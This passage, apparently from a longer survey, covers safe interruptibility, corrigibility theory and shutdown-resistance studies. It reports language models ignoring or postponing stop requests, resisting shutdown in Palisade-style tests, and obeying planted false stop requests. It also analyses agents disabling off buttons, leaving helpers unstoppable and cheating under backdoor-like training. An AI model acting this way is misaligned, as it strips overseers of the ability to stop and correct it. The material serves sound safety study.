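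P(Q<sub>t+1</sub> | Q<sub>t</sub>, s, a, θ) = P(Q<sub>t+1</sub> | Q<sub>t</sub>, s, a),

where Q<sub>t</sub> stands for the current tables of all the agents. This is a more modest promise than convergence on the best behaviour. Interruptions can still make some situations more frequent than others, and where a team could settle into several stable patterns, that may tip it towards one of them.

Joint-action learners, which observe every agent's action and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions, can meet both conditions if they explore enough and their learning rule is neutral. A rule is neutral if θ affects neither the update nor the experience it uses, once the situation, the joint action and the current tables are fixed. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because its experience includes a next action that an interruption may have forced. Joint-action learners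 need large tables. With five agents and ten possible actions each, a learner needs 100,000 entries for every situation, compared with ten if it tracks only its own actions.

Neutral rules are not enough for independent learners, which track only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent would play 0 nine times in ten when left alone, the first agent earns a reward 90 per cent of the time it plays 0. If interruptions take over the second agent half the time, this falls to 45 per cent, and the first agent cannot identify the cause because it does not track the second agent's actions. A joint-action learner would record that 0 with 0 earns a reward and 0 with 1 does not, which is true however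 often either agent is interrupted.

Engineers can repair independent learners by giving each one a signal after every step that shows whether any agent was interrupted, and discarding the steps where one was. This works only if an interruption doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If the operator interrupted only when a car reached a certain junction, deleting those steps would make the junction look unreachable. An engineer who watches for bad results and then marks the whole step as interrupted would introduce this bias. Orseau and Armstrong similarly warn about simply deleting interrupted histories.

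### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) tested the theory on a small grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step. The short route crossed a tile that stopped the agent half the time and held it there until the episode ended, at up to 100 steps. A longer route crossed a button that disabled the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid to study a language-model agent, gives returns of 42 for the short route when uninterrupted and 38 for the longer route.

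The detour earns much more reward on average. An interrupted episode ends at −100, so the short route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. Leike and colleagues therefore scored safety only on uninterrupted episodes, where the short route earns 4 more than the detour. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions its current policy takes, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

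Rainbow managed this only after a small change to its software. When the agent proposed to go left on the interruption tile but the mechanism forced it up, the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that going left got it nowhere. A safely interruptible algorithm can therefore lose that property if its software records the proposed action instead of the one taken.

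The grid test is now historical, but the difference between the algorithms still matters. A deployed coding agent usually learns nothing from being stopped, but it could learn to avoid interruption during training if developers score interrupted runs as failures. Training would then favour any behaviour that made interruptions rarer. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which include A2C. Leike and colleagues note that these methods are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every such method can easily be made safely interruptible.

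### Foresight and timing

Interruptibility changes only what an agent learns from being stopped. Yudkowsky points out in *Interruptibility* that an agent that has never been stopped could still foresee it and work out that it must keep running to reach its goal. He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knows about its own interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. Corrigibility research aims to prevent this, and he treats interruptibility as the part of that problem that concerns simpler learners.

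An agent should sometimes anticipate being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that its operators switch off at 2 a.m. every night, or that receives advance notice of a stop. The robot should not resist, but it should put down whatever it is carrying before it is switched off. An agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do that, and Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

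The theory also takes the initiation function as given, so it doesn't help an overseer decide when to interrupt. But it covers mistaken stops as well as justified ones, which helps somewhat when an engineer has an unreliable signal. She loses the interrupted work after a false alarm, but the agent doesn't also learn to avoid that kind of work.

### Language models told to stop

In several tests since 2025, some language models have continued a task despite an instruction to stop. These tests measure whether a model obeys a message, which is different from interruptibility. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction as only another consideration for the model to weigh, and notes that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions override the action itself, so they do not require the agent to obey.

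Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents stop when asked and whether a program outside the model can stop them. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received a request to halt during a routine server check and carried on in all 40 runs. When the request appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. When it appeared at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of its runs. In a further test with six models, an outside program ended the run whenever the halt signal appeared. This worked all 120 times. An engineer who wants an agent to stop should therefore use an outside program rather than rely on a message.

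Researchers disagree about why models ignore such messages. The best-known test, by the research group Palisade, warned models partway through a set of maths problems of a shutdown that would leave the set unfinished. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a plain instruction to allow the shutdown, the model complied at once in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. It complied in all 1,000 when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. The researchers concluded that the model had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

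BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports a one-week replication on one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones. By the rule of three, the true rate with the clarified instructions could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but the drop is too large to be chance. Palisade's own clarifications had been less successful. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs with Palisade's most forceful wording.

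One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that unclear instructions and self-preservation are not competing explanations. A model that continues because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task is already treating its own operation as a means to an end, and this reasoning is why people expect capable systems to resist shutdown. Explicit instructions may outweigh it in one situation without removing it from others. Another commenter replied that avoiding one shutdown to finish one task is different from a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay in operation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency. If the problem is ambiguity, clear wording is enough to fix it, but if the reasoning is general, the engineer would have to anticipate every situation in which it might lead the agent to resist shutdown.

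Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that such findings support predictions of catastrophe, gives four reasons for caution about Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions could remove it. The first reason still holds, but a newer test weakens the other three.

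In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of ordinary programming work, at ten different points and in six different wordings. They gave seven recent models a way to check that a request came from the operator. No model complied in every scenario. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers.

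Some of these failures look like misunderstandings. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was warned that its budget was nearly spent and ordered to stop, it took this as a reason to finish quickly. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for other failures. Qwen 3.8 27B, another Chinese model, disregarded a direct request to stop and not continue in 18.2 per cent of the developer conversations, and most failures in these conversations came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, it was usually doubt about the request or unfinished work, though this may not have been the real reason.

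Biyani and colleagues also tested stop requests that the models had no way to verify, and most models failed much more often. But a model that stops for anyone is no easier to control, because outsiders can stop it too. When the researchers planted false stop requests in files the models read while working, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed only one, but when it had no way to verify requests, it also ignored 23 per cent of the genuine ones on the same set of tasks.

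## Corrigibility: agents that do not work against correction

A safely interruptible agent may still foresee a shutdown and work to prevent it. Corrigibility is the disposition not to work against being corrected, changed or shut down, even when the agent understands what a shutdown would do to its plans.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard list of requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new subsystems, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

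Soares and colleagues want an agent with no motive to resist correction, rather than one whose motive is outweighed by a penalty. An agent that wants to deceive its programmers but is penalized for deception will look for ways to mislead them that the penalty does not cover. They compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerator inside a toaster that burns the bread.

### Corrigibility along a chain of components

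The requirement about subsystems matters most where components oversee other components. If the coordinator accepts shutdown but starts helpers that do not, the engineer can stop the coordinator, but the helpers will keep working and ignore her. Madison's chain of dependence could fail in the same way. If a department head obeyed the president but filled his offices with clerks nobody could dismiss, the president would control only the department head.

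An AI agent doing an ordinary task can start another agent or write a program that runs on its own, which adds to what its overseer must be able to stop. Giving each new part a working stop control takes a little time and computing power, and does nothing for the task. A corrigible agent therefore has to use some resources to keep its overseer's power intact. Soares and colleagues do not want it to use unlimited resources for this, since it might waste them repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, but they leave open how much it should use.

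### Utility indifference

One early design tries to remove an agent's motive for resistance by compensating it in utility. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person ready to destroy it with a detonator at the first sign of defection. The threat does not guarantee good behaviour, because the AI could try to take control of the detonator or the person. If the AI were indifferent to its own destruction, it would have no reason to try.

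Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down first is worth 0. Somebody will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the agent can disable the button, which subtracts 1 from its total. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while disabling it has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. Now suppose the designers credit the agent with 10 whenever it shuts down on command. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is still worth 9. The agent no longer has a reason to disable the button, although it has learned nothing about why anyone would want to stop it.

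The payment has to follow the agent's prospects. If it stays at 10 while the task rises in value to 15, leaving the button alone is worth 12.5 and disabling it is worth 14. If the task's value falls to 4, leaving the button alone is worth only 7, and the agent would gladly pay 1 to bring about its own shutdown and collect the 10. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for every action. Let U<sub>N</sub> be the agent's ordinary objective and U<sub>S</sub> an objective that rewards shutting down properly. The agent's score is U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> + f if somebody does, where

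f = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press].

They prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up anything just to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, this also means that the agent will not give up any utility to keep the button working. If the button is broken, the agent expects 10 from its task. A repair would use up 0.1, leaving 9.9 whether or not anyone then pressed the button, so the agent leaves it broken. For the same reason, it will not give up 0.1 to fit a stop control to a helper it has started. Changing U<sub>S</sub> to score a shutdown at −100 if the helper carries on running does not prevent this, because f rises to compensate the agent for a worse shutdown. Here f rises to 110, and the agent still expects 10 without the stop control and 9.9 with it.

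The payment can also give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press becomes 10, and the agent expects 10 either way. A coding agent with this design might arrange to be shut down whenever its tests fail, because it would then get credit as if the tests had passed.

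Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this second fault. They find the agent's neglect of buttons and helpers harder to fix, because the balancing itself causes it. The balancing makes the agent behave exactly like an ordinary one until somebody presses the button, so the agent has no reason to prepare for the press.

### Thornley's three theorems

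In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how widely the difficulty applies beyond utility indifference. He calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to, and useful if it otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero is shutdownable because it has no information about being shut down and no means of preventing it. Thornley's theorems concern agents that have both the information and the means.

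In the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices might make the chance of a press 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one, because this makes the outcome it prefers more likely. Most of the conditions are mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and have transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). The most disputable condition is that the agent cares about trying to interfere with the button only because of the effects.

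This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem limits how often an agent can lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that finds from zero to five facts, over either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is exactly indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two, so it must also prefer the long run with three to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to care when it shuts down. This assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one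 or is exactly indifferent.

The third theorem deals with the objection that interfering with a button takes effort. A useful agent must be patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. If it would give up 50 facts at one step to find 101 at the next, then on Thornley's assumptions it would also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown.

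Thorstad does not dispute the proof of the first theorem, but he points out that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. An agent that would rather keep running might also prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to defying the request, contrary to Thornley's disputable condition.

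Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He worries that developers could not tell whether an agent had learned to dislike interference in general or only the kinds it met in training. He also worries that they could not tell whether the dislike would be strong enough when interference offered an unusually large gain. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they would otherwise ignore people's wishes even when a catastrophe was at stake, and that Thornley has not shown that they would.

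Thorstad's reply is strongest against the prediction he is answering, that of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. But the engineer may want to stop an agent for ordinary reasons that give it no cause for alarm, such as the cost of running it. A request to stop also gives an agent reason to comply only if the request is evidence about something the agent cares about. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them. Whether a component responds to requests as Thorstad's dog does depends on its training, and its overseer cannot find out by reading its weights.

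### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own solution is to give agents incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between the two. For example, someone torn between a job in Paris and a job in Rome may still be torn after either employer offers another 100 euros a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer that job.

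In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if both runs last an hour, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. If it has to choose a length, it chooses at random and then does as well as it can in that time. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will never give anything up to make one length more likely and another less likely, a property he calls neutrality.

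Training an agent to choose at random takes an unusual reward. The agent plays the same short game many times, without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less for lengths it has chosen often. In round i, an agent that collects coins worth c earns

λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m,

where m is the most it could have collected in the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, a is how often it has chosen this length before, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, collecting everything in the second round earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and about 1.05 if it switches. An agent with no memory cannot deliberately alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

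Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this on very simple learners in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents on hundreds of small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. On new grids, the agents' choice of how long to run before shutdown varied a good deal. They also did 11 or 18 per cent better than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm, at collecting the coins available in the time they chose. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to the training grids.

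A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a test of neutrality on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one question, the model drafts a speech for a mayor. There is a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when the draft would score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The model can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30 per cent by giving up one point in either case. This raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its average would accept the trade. A neutral model would refuse, because the draft would score one point lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

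Before the special training, Qwen gave the option of influencing the shutdown an average probability of 0.62, and Llama gave it 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing the shutdown was the most likely answer fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less. This is encouraging, because the models had trained only on questions without probabilities. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence the shutdown, and these models still quite often would. They were also choosing among labelled answers, which is much easier to train than how an agent behaves with real tools on a long task.

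Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time. Cullen and colleagues avoid this problem in their scores by comparing each agent only with the best it could have done in the run length it chose, but they acknowledge that these scores don't measure usefulness in the everyday sense. They expect chance to determine the length in real use. When it does, a neutral agent works as though it could not affect when it will stop, rather than picking at random. Even so, in the speech example it turns down the option with the better average. An overseer would have little reason to accept that loss unless the agent could otherwise resist her.

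Neutrality also shares a weakness with utility indifference. Repairing a broken stop button makes shorter runs more likely, so a neutral agent will not give anything up to do it unless the repair is part of its task. Thornley acknowledges that he requires less than Soares and colleagues, who also require a corrigible agent to repair its button and build corrigible successors.

### An obedient agent and a vigilant human

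All these designs concern the agent, but an agent that stops when told to is no safer if nobody tells it. In *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt therefore put the human into the definition. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- Vigilance: the human tells it to whenever, given what she can observe, continuing would on average be worse for her than stopping.
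- Caution: shutting down at the outset would not on average leave her worse off.

Carey and Everitt call the combination shutdown instructability and prove that, when it holds, the human does not lose on average by using the agent. The reverse does not hold, because an agent may do good without obeying anyone.

Suppose the coding agent always stops on request, and each change it proposes is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6. An engineer who trusts the agent and allows every change loses 2 per change on average. An engineer who knows only that most of the changes are bad, and has no signal to tell her which, stops them all and gets 0. With a perfect signal, she would stop only the bad ones and average 4. The agent is equally obedient in all three cases, so the results differ only because of which changes the engineer stops.

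To be vigilant, she must draw the right conclusion from the faults she sees, even if she doesn't recognise them all. That includes knowing how far to trust the agent's test record and messages, which is hard when the agent is opaque. Caution can also fail, as it does for the software that flies an aircraft.

### Ranked objectives

Nayebi's own design gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The weights are far enough apart that gains on lower objectives cannot make up for a loss on the top one. For instance, with weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and a task worth between −10 and 10, an agent that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 200 points on the first objective and can recover at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 from truthfulness, low impact and the task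 combined.

Nayebi proves that this agent always waits for approval, regardless of what it and the human each know. Always waiting can leave the human worse off. In the file-deletion example, the user did better when the assistant asked about only one type of code, unless it could tell her which type it had.

The design also extends to agents that create other agents and to objectives that training has instilled only approximately. In the single-step case, the chance of a violation stays below a limit proportional to the errors in the objectives and the planning. But an overseer can rely on this limit only if she knows how large the errors are, and a trained language model does not have five separate objectives that she can inspect. The definitions also leave gaps. Nayebi counts a message as truthful if every sentence in it is true, so an agent could mislead the engineer by choosing which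 true things to report. Soares and colleagues similarly object that penalties work only against the conduct their definitions cover.

Nayebi shows that his agent benefits people on average if they are vigilant, but staying vigilant is tiring when an agent waits for approval at every step. If the engineer gave in to blanket approval, as Lee did with Claude Code, she would agree to every request the agent made.

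### Shutdown as the goal

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) for giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, which it would earn by doing useful work. If such an agent found a way to reach its own off button, it would press it. They compare this to a tripwire, because an agent that had just become able to escape human control would shut itself down instead of doing harm.

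The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had already raised, is that an agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button may do something harmful so that people will press it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, calls the proposal unorthodox and discusses whether and under what conditions it would be a good idea. Much depends on whether honest work is the agent's easiest route to shutdown. If finishing the log-in module takes all day and alarming the engineer takes a minute, the agent has a reason to alarm her.

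Dismissal punishes an official who wants to keep his job, but stopping a shutdown-seeking agent for misconduct rewards it. Designers would also have to specify exactly what the agent should seek to end. If its goal is only to stop its own instance, a hosting service that automatically resumes stopped work is just a minor obstacle. If its goal is that its weights never run again, it has a reason to interfere with far more than its own process.

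### What developers ask of their models

Developers of current language models rely less on these mathematical designs than on written guidelines used in training. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and generally to put this above their other ethical judgements. Claude may disagree with an instruction or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

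The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from pursuing self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as goals of their own. For long tasks, it also requires an agreed scope that includes a time or event after which the model and any sub-agents it has started must stop, unless somebody approves an extension. This is a practical version of the requirement that corrigibility pass to subsystems, and it does not rely on anyone remembering to shut them down.

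Guidelines describe how a developer wants a model to behave, but training may produce different behavior, as the ShutdownMod tests showed. A developer can revise a guideline quickly, but has to rerun the tests to find out whether the model's behavior has changed too.

### Corrigible to whom

Whether a corrigible component does good or harm depends on the people who correct it. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, since an agent can meet the requirements for shutdown and still do harm on average, or do good while violating them. Suppose an official orders the agents that handle benefits claims to reject every application from a district that voted against the president. Kessler would at least have resigned, but agents that accept every correction will carry out the order, and the official can have any agent that does not comply retrained. He has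 control in every sense discussed so far, and the applicants are worse off because of it.

To limit this, Anthropic's constitution separates correction from obedience. A model may refuse a harmful task, but it may not resist being stopped or retrained for refusing. If it has strong evidence that its legitimate overseers have lost control, for instance because somebody has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. The overseer can therefore still remove the component but has less power to direct it. This would slow down the official in the benefits office, though he could keep replacing or retraining agents until one complied.

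An overseer who has been deceived needs to be told so. If a false security report persuades the engineer to restore an old, vulnerable version of the log-in module, a coding agent that has noticed the error can tell her. Soares and colleagues' ban on deception helps here, especially if it covers misleading silence. But if the agent believes the report too, it will restore the old version as instructed, and its corrigibility will make her mistake easier to carry out.

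An overseer still needs the power to remove a component that she believes is fully corrigible, because the component is opaque and she could be wrong about it. How much that power depends on corrigibility varies with what the component can reach. An agent that cannot interfere with the outside program that stops it is shutdownable for much the same reason as MuZero. If it is also corrigible, it reports honestly, repairs its controls, and has helpers that stop when it does. If a component can interfere with the program, removal works only as long as the component allows it, and the overseer is relying on a disposition that she has no sure way to check. So she would do well to keep the outside program, and to keep it out of the component's reach, even if every test suggests that the component would stop when asked.

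## Whether a replacement behaves differently

When an outside program stops the coding agent, the engineer still needs the code written. She can replace the agent by restarting the same weights with an empty context, having the weights retrained, moving to a later version from the same developer, or switching to a model from an independent developer.

| Replacement | What it changes | What may carry over |
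|---|---|---|
| Restart the same weights | The conversation so far and anything it led the agent to do | Every fault in the weights, and any in the instructions and files that the new instance receives |
| Retrain the weights | Behaviour that the new training data covers | Behaviour that the data misses or only suppresses |
| Use the developer's later version | The weights, and results on many individual tasks | Faults from a shared base model, shared data or shared methods |
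| Use an independent developer's model | The weights, the training methods and the company responsible | Faults that come from public data and common methods |

A restarted model can seem fixed when it still has the same fault. Models choose their words partly at random, so a fault in the weights may appear in only some runs. If the coding agent deletes password checks in one run out of five, a restarted copy has a four in five chance of behaving well on its first run. The engineer would need 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of a faulty copy producing them by luck fell below 5 per cent.

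When a developer hosts the model, the engineer also can't be sure that a restart gives her the same system. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. An unannounced change in the infrastructure may have caused this, but a single failure could also be chance.

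### Retraining a known fault

Retraining can work well when people know exactly what is wrong. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong option. On questions the model answered correctly without a hint, adding one made it switch to the wrong option 26.1 per cent of the time before this training and 70.3 per cent afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions, each with a correct worked answer, reduced the rate to 5.9 per cent. A method that also trained the model to recover from half-finished bad answers reduced it to 2 per cent.

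The choice of method mattered a great deal. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate after reinforcement learning alone was 74.8 per cent, slightly higher than before, and accuracy on ordinary questions nearly halved. The researchers could write such precise training examples only because they knew what triggered the cheating. For a second type of faulty model, which gave harmful answers to many kinds of everyday questions, they had to use general safety data instead.

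In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training did not reliably remove hidden behaviours that they had deliberately trained into models (recounted in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025). Later work has been more encouraging about some faults. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on bad answers of one narrow kind, which made them misbehave much more widely. Retraining them on good answers brought the misbehaviour close to zero in most cases, even when the good answers were about something else. But He and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour only shallowly, and that further training easily brings it back.

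Later training can also weaken good behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless, unrelated training eroded the behaviour that alignment training had installed in two versions of Qwen3-32B. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same in agents that use tools, but 84 per cent of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. He suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap more in such tasks. Nobody can yet predict reliably which behaviours will survive further training, so an overseer who retrains a component has to repeat the tests it passed before as well as the one it failed.

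### Traits that pass through training data

Suppose the engineer stops using the coding agent and trains a fresh copy of the same base model on the thousands of changes the agent wrote that passed review. She first removes every change that touches a password check. This filtering may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers without giving it the instruction. When they ask for its favourite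 animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. According to Askin and colleagues, Cloud's team also found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

The effect seemed to require the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the network's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires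 a similar shift. A different model represents cats in a different direction, so the same numbers do not give it the trait.

Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the default prompt it had trained with and in 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer even when they trained the whole network. They also found it between models that did not share a base, though there it was usually much weaker. Among students whose preference ended up higher than in any comparison model trained on neutral data, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher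 and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

These experiments show that removing the visible examples of a fault from the data may not be enough. They mostly used small models and harmless preferences for animals, so a tendency to delete password checks might not spread in the same way. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), three lines of models passed on a preference for owls through ten generations. The share of answers that expressed it fell from 55.6 per cent in the first generation to 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while none of the base model's 300 answers expressed it. The engineer would be safer training the new agent on work by people, or by a model she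 has better reason to trust.

### Later versions from the same developer

A developer's next model is often better on average, but an average doesn't show which results improved and which declined. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive commercial models on several benchmarks and found both reliable improvements and reliable losses in all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark. Even where the average rose, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3 per cent of the test items.

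Some of these losses are trivial to a human reader. On a test of following instructions, the latest upgrade lost 3.9 points under strict scoring but 0.04 under more lenient scoring, so the answers had mostly changed in form. But form matters when other software reads the output. *Test Before You Deploy* records one Claude version that wrote JavaScript when asked for Python and another that wrapped its results in an extra layer of data. The engineer would notice the JavaScript at once, but the extra layer might make the testing agent skip a file.

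She also can't easily tell in advance which tasks a new version will do worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested ways to predict this across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on code and harder mathematics.

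An update may not remove the fault that prompted it. If the developer built the new version on the same base model, or trained it on the old version's output, the new version may have the same fault. Even a developer that started from scratch may have used the same data and rewards, which could reproduce the fault. Customers often have no way to find out how the developer made the new version.

### Errors that independent developers share

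A replacement model from another company may still make the same mistakes, even if it doesn't share a base model with the original. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. On the other, which had 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent if errors were random.

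Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so an engineer who swaps one leading model for another may still get many of the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An overseer may therefore mistake a replacement for an independent source.

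The pattern appears in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

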